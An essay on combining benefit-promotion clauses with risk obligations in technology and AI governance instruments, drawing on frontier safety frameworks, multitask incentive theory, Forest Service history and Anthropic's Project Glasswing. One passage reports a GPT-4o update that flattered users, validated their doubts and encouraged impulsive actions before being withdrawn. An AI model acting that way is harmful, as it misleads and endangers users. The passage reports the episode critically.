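# Combining Benefit Promotion and Risk Mitigation in One Governance Instrument

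## How benefit duties and risk duties come to share one document

A governance instrument is any document, such as a statute, an agency's mandate, a voluntary code or a company safety policy, that sets duties for those who build, deploy or oversee a technology. Governance instruments for dangerous technologies deal mostly with harm. Some also direct the same agency or company to spread the technology's benefits, and people who write and study regulation disagree about whether the two duties belong together. Some worry that a duty to promote a technology weakens the duty to protect people from it, or gives a developer an excuse for a release that safety alone would have ruled out. Others worry that people who are held accountable only for harm will block or delay things that would have done a great deal of good.

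The standard example from government is the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted the nuclear industry and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. In its backgrounder *Fixing FAA’s air traffic control safety conflict*, the think tank Reason Foundation describes this conflict of interest as a key factor in the split. Among AI companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to explaining whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

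A benefit clause requires an actor to promote, deliver or take account of a technology's benefits, and a risk obligation requires an actor to assess, limit or prevent harm. An agency has a dual mandate when the law requires it both to promote an industry and to regulate that industry's safety.

Critics of benefit clauses fear two kinds of damage, dilution and cover. Dilution occurs when a benefit clause reduces the effort, money or strictness applied to risk obligations. This can happen without bad faith, as when an agency with twenty inspectors moves five of them to helping exporters. Cover occurs when someone uses a benefit clause to justify a decision that the risk obligations alone would not have allowed. For example, a company that has already decided to release a model for commercial reasons might point to the diseases the model could help cure. Dilution should show up in budgets, staffing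 and enforcement records, while the evidence for cover is in the reasons people give for particular decisions.

A safety document can include benefits because a legislature wants an industry to grow and sets up one agency to both promote and regulate it. It can also include them because of how it defines risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. Under ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a standard for product safety, risk is the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that uses ISO 31000 as its template therefore considers benefits from the start, whereas one that uses Guide 51 has to add them deliberately.

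### Frontier safety frameworks

Much of the recent argument concerns frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' published policies for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and twelve companies had published them when METR compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies use various names for these documents, including "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier AI framework".

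Most frameworks work roughly the same way. The company picks a few routes to catastrophe, typically biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each route, it describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new protections. It then tests its models, and when one reaches a threshold, the company tightens its security against theft and its safeguards against misuse. Nine of the twelve policies METR compared contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

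Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily, but the law has started to rely on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. What counts as a violation is still unclear. A loosely worded benefit clause could make a violation harder to prove, which is a reason to examine how such clauses are drafted.

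### Five forms of benefit clause

Benefit clauses differ a good deal in what they do. Most fit one of five forms, shown here with invented specimens:

- A statement of purpose: "This policy exists so that society can enjoy the gains from advanced AI."
- A duty of equal rank: "The Agency shall promote the growth of the industry and shall protect the public from its hazards."
- A balancing test: "A developer may release a model when its expected benefits exceed its expected harms."
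- An exception to a risk obligation: "The waiting period in section 4 does not apply to a model that a public hospital urgently needs."
- A separate promise to deploy for good causes: "The company will give researchers on neglected diseases free access to its models."

A balancing test changes decisions most directly because it is the rule for deciding. Google's *AI Principles* include one, committing the company to develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". "Substantially" means the benefits must exceed the risks by some margin, though Google does not specify how large.

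An exception also changes decisions, but only in the cases it covers, so its effect depends almost entirely on its wording. An exception for what society "urgently needs" is fairly narrow, while one for anything that "would benefit society" would exempt nearly everything the rule covers. Benefits can have a similar effect without an explicit exception. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, discuss a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" and argue that deciding whether a developer has met it should include considering how much a safeguard would make the system less useful. On their reading, a developer could leave out a safeguard that made a medical system much worse at catching errors.

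A duty of equal rank can also change a decision, but the text doesn't show by how much. The specimen contains no instruction for cases where growth and protection conflict, so officials have to decide how to weigh them. They may do so without announcing it, through the budget or the choice of which inspections to postpone. A dual mandate is therefore the natural place to look for dilution.

A statement of purpose affects only how people interpret the rest of the document. It has little effect on a precise risk obligation, such as a limit of one in a million, but matters more where the obligation is vague, because a reader who must decide what "acceptable" means will look to the purpose for help. AI frameworks are often vague in this way. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them and found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major steps like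 pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

A separate promise to deploy a model for good causes does not itself change the decision whether to release it. A duty to give disease researchers free access, for example, applies only after the model has passed its safety checks. The promise can still dilute safety work if the staff who must keep it come from the safety team, and a delivery date adds pressure to finish testing quickly.

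### Three neighbouring disputes

Arguments about benefit clauses are easily confused with arguments about the costs of regulation. Regulators routinely compare what a safety measure costs with the harm it prevents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which explains its method in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001 for this purpose. The benefit in that calculation is safety itself, whereas a benefit clause concerns the good that the regulated technology does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats the weighing of an activity's harms against its benefits as one trade-off, and the money, time and effort of reducing risk as another. The two can overlap in practice. When a rule would ban a product, HSE counts consumers' loss of choice among the rule's costs, so a technology's benefits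 can enter the calculation even without a benefit clause.

Regulatory capture is a different problem from a dual mandate. It occurs when an industry comes to steer its regulator's decisions, for example through lobbying or through officials who hope for jobs in the industry. This can happen to an agency with only a safety mandate, and it need not happen to one with a dual mandate. Congress can end a dual mandate by striking the word "promote" from the statute, but capture needs other remedies because the amendment doesn't change the officials' career prospects. The two problems are hard to tell apart in real cases, because under a promotional mandate an industry's requests look like part of the agency's job.

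Finally, a firm can face a conflict between profit and safety whether or not its policy mentions benefits. Anthropic acknowledges that safety work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. A benefit clause lets an executive defend a risky release in more respectable terms, by citing medical research rather than next quarter's revenue. Even a disinterested regulator can struggle to separate public benefit from income. When maritime regulators worked out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death, they borrowed a ratio from aviation and estimated the benefits from company revenues. Koessler and colleagues object that this method would work badly for AI, since revenue may not reflect the value of a fundamental scientific advance.

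### Three decision rules and a worked example

The practical effect of a benefit clause depends on the decision rule around it. In what follows, H is the expected harm of releasing a model, B is the expected benefit, and L is a limit fixed in advance.

A risk limit forbids release when H is greater than L, whatever B may be. In aviation, for example, under US guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. HSE explains such limits in terms of equity. Everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection, so a risk above the limit is unacceptable "whatever the benefits".

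A balancing test allows release when B is greater than H. It contains no L.

A limit-first rule rejects any option whose risk exceeds a set limit, then accepts a remaining option only if its benefits outweigh its risk. British safety regulation comes close to this. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats risks above an upper limit as unacceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a zone below that limit, where people will tolerate risks "in order to secure benefits", provided that operators keep them as low as reasonably practicable. For UK nuclear plants, the zone is a one in a million to one in 10,000 chance per plant-year of killing a member of the public.

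Suppose a developer has three models, harm and benefit are measured in the same arbitrary unit, and L is 5. The lower half of the table shows the same models after the developer triples the benefits it claims and changes nothing else.

| Model | Harm (H) | Benefit (B) | Risk limit | Balancing test | Limit-first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| B | 8 | 20 | fail | pass | fail |
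| C | 3 | 10 | pass | pass | pass |
| A, benefit × 3 | 2 | 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| B, benefit × 3 | 8 | 60 | fail | pass | fail |
| C, benefit × 3 | 3 | 30 | pass | pass | pass |

At the original figures, only model C passes the limit-first rule, which is stricter than the other two rules because a model must satisfy both of them. Model A is fairly safe and would pass a risk limit alone even though it does more harm than good, so taking account of benefits can make an instrument stricter. European medical-device rules guard against such cases by requiring a manufacturer to reduce risk as far as possible and also to show that the overall balance of risk and benefit is acceptable, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain.

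Tripling the claimed benefits gets all three models through the balancing test. Under the limit-first rule, it gets model A through but not model B, and no larger multiple would change that. Exaggeration can still get a model approved under a limit-first rule, but only if the model's expected harm is 5 or less. A balancing test has no such limit, so a model with an expected harm of 50 passes if the developer can make a case for a benefit of 51.

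Under the limit-first rule, developers are still tempted to shade the figures, though mainly in the estimate of harm. If the developer reports model B's harm as 4 instead of 8, model B passes under every rule in the table. Koessler and colleagues list this among the main objections to risk thresholds, because a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates and the estimates are uncertain enough to let them. Changing the baseline can also bring model B under the limit. Some developers measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and technologies already pose. If rival models already account for 6 of model B's 8 units, its marginal risk is 2, well below the limit. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when baselines shift in this way, the total risk across the industry can rise without anyone noticing.

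In Koessler and colleagues' view, benefits should always count when people set the limit, and the familiar advice to ignore benefits above the limit applies only when they use it. A regulator who thought AI exceptionally valuable could set L at 9, and model B would pass legitimately. The limit-first rule requires people to decide how much risk the technology's potential benefits justify before they know which product is awaiting approval.

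Real decisions about AI seldom have such precise figures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frontier safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Figures for benefits are no firmer. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. This is a bigger problem for the balancing test than for the limit-first rule, though the limit-first rule still needs a credible estimate of harm.

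The limit-first rule also gives up model B's net benefit. At the original figures, that is 12 units, compared with 7 for model C. If the tripled claims are true, it is 52. Whether the limit justifies that loss depends largely on how far anyone can trust a developer's account of its own benefits, and on how bad the worst outcomes within model B's 8 units of expected harm could be.

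## The case for keeping promotion out of safety instruments

Supporters of separation want safety instruments to contain no benefit clauses, leaving growth, access and good causes to a different agency or document. Nobody applying such an instrument would have to trust a developer's account of its own benefits. Supporters may value the benefits as highly as anyone does, but they worry about how people behave when they have to answer for both goals. They expect officials and managers to put their effort into benefits, which arrive quickly and are easy to count, while avoided disasters are invisible. They also argue that these people could defend almost any result afterwards, because nobody has laid down how much benefit excuses how much risk. The first problem would dilute safety work and the second would provide cover for risky decisions, and either could occur without the other.

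### Why prevention earns little credit

When a new drug reaches patients, people can count them within months, but successful safety work leaves nothing similar to count. Repenning and Sterman (2001) made this complaint in the title of an article on process improvement, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*.

The problem is worst for rare disasters. Suppose a well-run plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a neglected plant has a one in 100 chance. The well-run plant has a 99% chance of going ten years without an accident, and the neglected one has about a 90% chance. An overseer who sees ten accident-free years therefore learns very little about which kind of plant it is. When harms are frequent, as with road deaths, a safety agency can watch them fall from one year to the next and take some of the credit.

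Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US election returns with government spending on natural disasters. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though each dollar of preparedness prevents an estimated $15 or so of future damage. Later research suggests that voters care more about preparedness than this finding implies. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper, adds that legislators typically believe the public prefers relief. That belief may be enough to support the case for separation, because a legislator who expects no credit for prevention has little reason to fund it. Disaster relief is only roughly comparable to promoting a technology, though both produce visible results.

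### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when one person has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of the results. They begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, and that under some conditions a flat salary works better than any bonus, even when the test accurately measures the skills it covers.

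A simplified version of their model shows why. An agency divides its work between promotion effort, p, and safety effort, s. Each unit of promotion effort earns a reward a, and each unit of safety effort earns a reward b. The rewards need not be money: a bigger budget or a friendly hearing in Congress would do. Effort also has a cost:

cost = ½(p² + s²) + γps

Because of the squared terms, each extra unit of work on a task costs more than the one before. The number γ (gamma), which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. When γ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and work on one raises the cost of the other, as happens when both need the same engineers. When γ is negative, they are complements, and work on one lowers the cost of the other.

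The agency keeps adding effort to a task until the reward for a little more equals the cost of a little more. For safety that extra cost is s + γp, and for promotion it is p + γs. An agency that does some of both therefore settles where

b = s + γp and a = p + γs.

Rearranging the second equation gives p = a − γs. Putting that into the first gives

s = (b − γa) / (1 − γ²).

If γ is positive, a larger reward for promotion means less safety effort. Suppose γ = 0.5 and b = 0.6. When a is 0, the agency does no promotion, so the formula, which assumes some of both kinds of work, does not apply. The agency works on safety until s equals b, which is 0.6. When a is 1, s is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.75, or about 0.13, and p is about 0.93. Safety effort has fallen by more than three-quarters because promotion work made each unit of safety work harder, even though the reward for safety and the agency's concern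 about accidents did not change.

The table gives safety effort for several rewards and three values of γ, with b fixed at 0.6.

| Reward for promotion (a) | Substitutes (γ = 0.5) | Unrelated tasks (γ = 0) | Complements (γ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

Even when promotion and safety work are substitutes, a reward for promotion of up to 0.3 doesn't harm safety work, because it is too small to draw the agency into promotion. At 1.2, the agency stops working on safety. But when the two are complements, raising the reward from 0 to 1 nearly doubles safety effort.

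The argument depends heavily on whether γ is positive in real organisations. Competition for staff time raises γ, since an inspector can't spend the same afternoon at a plant and at a trade fair. γ is lower when promotion work teaches staff about risks, as when engineers who help to build a reactor learn where it is likely to fail. Some AI work also serves both goals. For example, a developer that stops its model inventing drug doses makes it safer and more useful. Separation looks most attractive where skilled staff are scarce and the two goals compete for time, as they do when a company must choose between releasing a model now and testing it for another month.

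The worked example also holds the reward for safety at 0.6, but an overseer could raise it. With a at 1, a safety reward of 0.95 would bring safety effort back to 0.6 and still leave promotion effort at 0.7. However, the overseer has to attach the reward to some measurement. If the measurement is poor, a large part of the reward depends on luck, and an agency that collects a large bonus for ten clean years may just have been fortunate. People who dislike risk want compensation for this uncertainty. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, that compensation rises with the variance of the measurement error and with the square of the reward.

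When nobody can measure a task at all, an overseer can use rewards to encourage it only by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. In the example with γ at 0.5, each unit of promotion effort displaces half a unit of safety effort. An overseer who cannot raise b should therefore offer nothing for promotion if a unit of safety effort is worth more than twice a unit of promotion effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use similar reasoning to explain why home-renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are costly and easy to verify. The owner can't measure care or attention to detail, and a builder chasing the bonus would skimp on them. Their proof that a flat fee is best assumes that builders take some care without extra pay, and that a job done with no care is worthless to the owner. Both assumptions are plausible for a safety agency whose staff believe in the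 work and whose industry could at worst do more harm than all its products are worth.

Two other results in the paper bear on institutional design. Employers should restrict outside activities most tightly when performance in the main job is hard to measure, so an official on a fixed salary should have less freedom to pursue private business at work than a salesperson on commission. An employer who divides many tasks between two people should give one the tasks easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest. In government, this division would mean a promotional agency with growth targets and a separate safety agency with a steady budget.

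### Agencies with conflicting goals

In *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Biber applies this theory to US federal agencies. He argues that they systematically neglect goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more easily measured ones. A hard-to-measure goal that doesn't conflict with others is fairly safe. Neglect can occur without lazy officials or capture by industry. It can occur even when officials want exactly what Congress wants, because Congress can't be sure that they do and has to judge them by the results it can see.

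Biber finds conflicting goals throughout the government. The Food and Drug Administration has to keep unsafe drugs off the market and review new drugs promptly, and the Federal Aviation Administration has to develop air transport and keep it safe. The Federal Bureau of Investigation long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings at the expense of drug distribution and organised crime, which were harder to investigate and prosecute and carried more risk of scandal and corruption.

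His main case is the US Forest Service. An 1897 law directed the managers of the national forests to protect timber and water. Congress added recreation, grazing and wildlife to the list in 1960, and in 1976 it gave more explicit instructions to protect plants and animals. Logging nevertheless kept increasing through the late 1970s and the 1980s. Timber is easy to count, and the Service set timber quotas and judged its staff by them. Wildlife is much harder to count. One researcher estimated in the mid-1980s that tracking a single bird species in one forest could cost over $1 million a year.

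The Service was also slow to collect information it could have had. In 1991 Congress's auditors found that it regularly skipped the wildlife monitoring it had promised in its plans. According to a history that Biber cites, officials had a "fundamental desire not to know more" about what logging did to the spotted owl, a bird that depends on old forests. This suggests a more troubling possibility than the multitask model, which assumes that no one controls how hard safety is to measure, because people who gained from one goal had some control over how well anyone could measure the damage to the other.

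Biber acknowledges that the Forest Service is an imperfect test of the theory. The White House and members of Congress pressed for more logging, timber sales helped fund the agency, and most of its professional staff had trained as foresters. Timber was also the older goal, and Biber thinks agencies tend to stick with their original mission. That tendency might protect safety if Congress later gave a promotional duty to an agency founded as a safety regulator.

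Simulations give some support to the idea that organisations work better with fewer goals. In *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009), simulated organisations with many weakly related performance measures froze because their members could not find any choice that improved results on all of them. They did better when managers gave them only a subset of the goals. This is a reason to give an agency few goals, though it would favour an agency devoted purely to promotion as much as one devoted purely to safety.

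Biber's diagnosis suits supporters of separation better than his advice does. He compares several remedies, and splitting the agency is only one of them.

| Remedy | US example | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Congress takes the decision back | The Wilderness Act of 1964, which reserves to Congress the power to create wilderness areas | Congress has had to pass dozens of further statutes, and it delegates in order to save time |
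| Split the agency | The Immigration and Naturalization Service, which Congress divided into three under a 2002 law | Goals that meet in the same decision still need a coordinator |
| Change the agency's culture | The National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects | It works best under outside pressure, and evidence of its overall effect is ambiguous |
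| Have another agency comment | Wildlife agencies' comments on licences for hydroelectric dams | The licensing agency can ignore the comments |
| Have another agency set binding limits | The Endangered Species Act, which citizens can enforce in court | Consultation and lawsuits are slow and expensive, and the protective goal may crowd out the others |

Biber expects splitting agencies to have a "quite limited" role. He argues that it would be silly to put separate agencies in charge of logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land. Somebody would have to settle their disputes, and that coordinator would have all the conflicting goals again. Releasing an AI model raises the same difficulty. Two bodies can study the risks and the benefits separately, but someone still has to decide whether to release the model.

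A supporter of separation can accept this as long as the safety body has a veto. Among Biber's remedies, the closest match is the Endangered Species Act, under which a wildlife agency reviews whether other agencies' projects would jeopardise a species. He thinks this kind of oversight is probably the most effective way to make an agency take a neglected goal seriously, especially when citizens can sue. He cites research connecting a large drop in national-forest logging with lawsuits over the spotted owl. He illustrates the drawback with the Port of Oakland in California, which wanted to dredge San Francisco Bay so it could expand. Several agencies, each with a narrow goal, held vetoes, and years of environmental reviews and litigation failed to settle whether the dredging could go ahead.

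### Why a breach becomes hard to prove

A benefit clause could make a safety document harder to enforce even if it diverted no effort from safety. Suppose a company's policy reads: "We will not release a model that fails the biosecurity test." An outsider can prove a breach by showing that a model failed and the company released it anyway. If the policy adds "unless the benefits to society justify release", the outsider must also show that the benefits fell short, using figures that mostly only the company has and a standard that nobody has written down. The company can cite the test if it holds the model back and the benefits if it releases it, so either decision complies with the policy.

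American courts have faced this problem with the Forest Service. In the Ninth Circuit's *Perkins v. Bergland* (1979), two brothers sued after the Service, citing damage from overgrazing, cut one brother's permit from 517 cattle to 266 and the other's from 158 to 58. They argued that the 1960 law on multiple uses of the forests contained standards a court could use to judge the cuts. The law requires the agency to give "due consideration" to the relative values of different resources and to choose the combination that best meets the people's needs. The judges found no "concrete limits upon agency discretion" in this language. They said the statute "breathe[s] discretion at every pore", a phrase from an earlier case about a different multiple-use law, on classifying public land. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Strickland v. Morton* also quotes the phrase.

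In that dispute the discretion helped to protect the land, but Zaelke (1973), in *Controlling Forest Service Discretion Under the Multiple Use Act*, had complained that agencies managing land under such standards often damaged or overlooked environmental values. Agencies could defend either choice with the same wording. This fits the separation argument, which predicts that outsiders will lose influence over the decision, whichever way it goes.

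The judges still sent the brothers' case back so that a lower court could check whether the agency's factual findings about the range were arbitrary. Some breaches likewise remain easy to prove under a benefit clause. A company that promised to run a test and never ran it has broken its promise, however valuable the model is. Outsiders mainly lose the ability to challenge the final weighing of risks against benefits.

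Vague risk obligations can have the same effect without any mention of benefits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on promises that the US government obtained from 2023 onwards. The promises contained no criteria for judging whether a company had kept them, so the researchers wrote thirty yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgments, partly because of the ambiguous wording. They gave companies credit for helpful steps even when other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

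Protecting children is a risk obligation, so keeping benefit promotion in a separate instrument would not have made that promise easier to enforce. Nor would it make the hedged wording that Stelling and colleagues found in frontier safety frameworks easier to enforce. Removing a benefit clause restores an outsider's ability to prove a breach only if the remaining obligation is precise.

### Companies that would deploy anyway

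The most common reply to the separation argument is that companies want to release their products whatever their safety policies contain. Revenue, investors and competition already give them reasons to deploy. In the model, *a* is high even without a benefit clause, and deleting the clause barely lowers it.

All sixteen companies that Wang and colleagues scored had reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market incentives. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The scores rest on public documents, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security private, but the pattern is what one would expect if the market rewards companies for reporting capabilities and gives them little reward for protecting weights.

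OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gave more weight to measurable approval than to a warning that was hard to quantify. In April 2025 it prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their welfare. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it within days. Ordinary product metrics were enough to lead to the launch, and OpenAI's explanation does not mention a benefit clause.

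On dilution, the reply is largely right about companies but less convincing about government agencies. Agencies usually depend less on sales than companies do, although timber sales helped fund the Forest Service. More of an agency's reward for promotion therefore comes from its legal mandate and the legislators who enforce it, so removing the promotional duty could reduce that reward considerably.

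Supporters of separation can still argue that because commercial incentives are already strong, a safety instrument should not add to them. In the worked example, if a is already 1, raising it by another 0.1 cuts safety effort by about half, from 0.13 to 0.07. The size of that effect depends on invented numbers, and a sentence in a policy document may add much less than 0.1.

A better answer starts from Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that restrictions can replace rewards. Even if nobody can remove the commercial reward for deployment, a rule can forbid deployment under stated conditions. OpenAI chose this kind of remedy after the April update. It committed to blocking launches when proxy measurements or testers' judgment pointed to problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even if user metrics looked good. Such a rule is useful only if good metrics cannot override it. A clause allowing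 release whenever users would benefit enough would bring back the reasoning that led to the mistake.

A benefit clause also makes safety objections inside a company easier to override. Under a policy that mentions only risk, a safety lead can object that a release is forbidden. An executive who wants to go ahead must then break or amend the policy, and if the policy is public, outsiders have a chance of noticing. With a benefit clause, the executive can reply that the policy allows the company to weigh the release's benefits against its risks. The commercial pressure is the same under both policies, but the benefit clause lets the executive go ahead without a breach or an amendment that outsiders could find. A risk-only policy loses this advantage if it merely asks the company to "consider" holding a model back, because the executive can then go ahead without breaking or amending it.

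## The case for weighing benefits and risks in the same instrument

People who want benefits and risks weighed together think that whoever makes a decision should answer for all its consequences, including the good that a refusal prevents. Supporters of separation rely on companies and their customers to press for a technology's benefits, which these critics consider too optimistic, especially where a regulator can refuse permission. Some of the critics favour a balancing test, while others would settle for a duty to consider benefits alongside a risk limit. They make four arguments, and a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

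### Losses from excessive caution

Refusing or delaying a good product does harm. If a regulator holds back for two years an AI system that catches tumours doctors miss, some patients die who would have lived. On this view, their deaths count as much as deaths from a faulty system would. Nobody notices these patients, because no one can say which of them the system would have saved, whereas the victims of a faulty system can be identified and they or their families can sue. Supporters of separation complain that nobody notices the disasters that safety work prevents, but the same complaint applies to the benefits lost through delay.

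The Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture* discusses the economist Clare Leaver's "minimal squawk" hypothesis, which holds that officials who care about their careers may distort their decisions to avoid public criticism. If criticism follows mainly from approving something harmful, they will approve too little.

Suppose a product brings a benefit of 10 units if it is safe and does 40 units of harm if it is not. On average it does more good than harm if the chance that it is unsafe is below 20%. Now suppose an official takes the full blame for any harm but only a quarter of the blame for lost benefits. To that official the benefit is worth only 2.5 units, so approval makes sense only when the chance is below about 6%. The official will refuse every product between 6% and 20%, although approving them would do more good than harm on average. An official who takes no blame for lost benefits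 will refuse any product that might cause harm. Critics of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and of drug regulators accuse them of similar over-caution. On this view, a benefit clause corrects an existing bias.

The problem with this argument is that refusals also provoke complaints. A company that is refused approval complains at once, often with the help of lobbyists and members of Congress, while people harmed by an approved product may take years to fall ill and longer to learn why. An official who wants to avoid complaints would then approve too much. Leaver's hypothesis therefore predicts that officials will be too cautious where harm is sudden and easy to trace, as in a plane crash, and too lenient where it is slow or spread across many people.

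The argument also fits a licensing agency much better than an AI company's own safety policy. The executives who decide on a release already answer to investors for lost sales, so they are unlikely to give lost benefits a weight as low as the quarter in the example. Even for an agency, a legislature could reduce unjustified refusals with deadlines, a right of appeal or a duty to publish reasons, without letting a large benefit excuse a breach of a risk limit.

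### Benefits that reduce risk: Project Glasswing

Some benefits reduce the same harm that a safety document is meant to prevent. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them, but it can also help programmers fix them. Assessing only the attacks leaves out part of the model's effect on security.

Anthropic faced this choice in April 2026 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations to help them secure their software, rather than releasing it generally. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

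Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled people. It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely. Withholding the model from everyone would have left the flaws in place for whoever controlled the next capable model to find.

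Suppose restricted access to a model adds one unit of expected harm, through theft or misuse, but enables repairs that remove three. A rule that counts only the harm the model causes would favour allowing no access. Counting the repairs as well would reverse that result, because restricted access lowers total expected harm by two units.

Early results supported the programme. In *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by late May. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the resulting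 findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62% were confirmed as high or critical.

Repairs went much more slowly. By then the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after open-source projects, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic conceded that a period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly brings new risks. It nonetheless extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in June, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

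In November the gap between finding and fixing flaws became the main criticism of the project. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since early September Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes. Only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck could trace to Anthropic had been used in real attacks, which VulnCheck took as a sign that the danger was overstated. That figure is hard to interpret, because a programme that got flaws patched before criminals found them would also produce a low number.

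The least favourable count of fixes available comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with the dashboard Anthropic (2026) uses to track its reports. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 629, or about one in eight. Most of its 37,966 findings were candidates that no outside firm had checked. Neither count of fixes includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, so the total benefit is larger than 629 fixes, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

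The complaint about maintainers' workload is better supported. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities because it lacked people to check them. It offered projects a scanner whose results they could sort through themselves, and it sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, suggests how much work such reports can create. Poireault reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November. Of the 34 that Stenberg analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

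Supporters of separation can accept everything Anthropic argued for Glasswing and still want no benefit clause. Fewer break-ins mean less expected harm, so they can be counted as a reduction in risk even in a document that covers only risk. Such a document would have to define risk as the total harm people face with and without the release, since a definition limited to harm the model itself causes would exclude the repairs. This argument does not support counting other kinds of benefits, such as scientific discoveries or cheaper services.

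Reductions in risk also need a strict measure, because developers could describe many releases as defensive. The number of discovered flaws is a poor measure, because a flaw does not become less dangerous until someone fixes it. That number grew by nearly 12,000 in two months while the number of fixes barely changed. A developer that wants credit for improving security should have to count patches, preferably ones that users have installed.

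### Tasks that depend on each other

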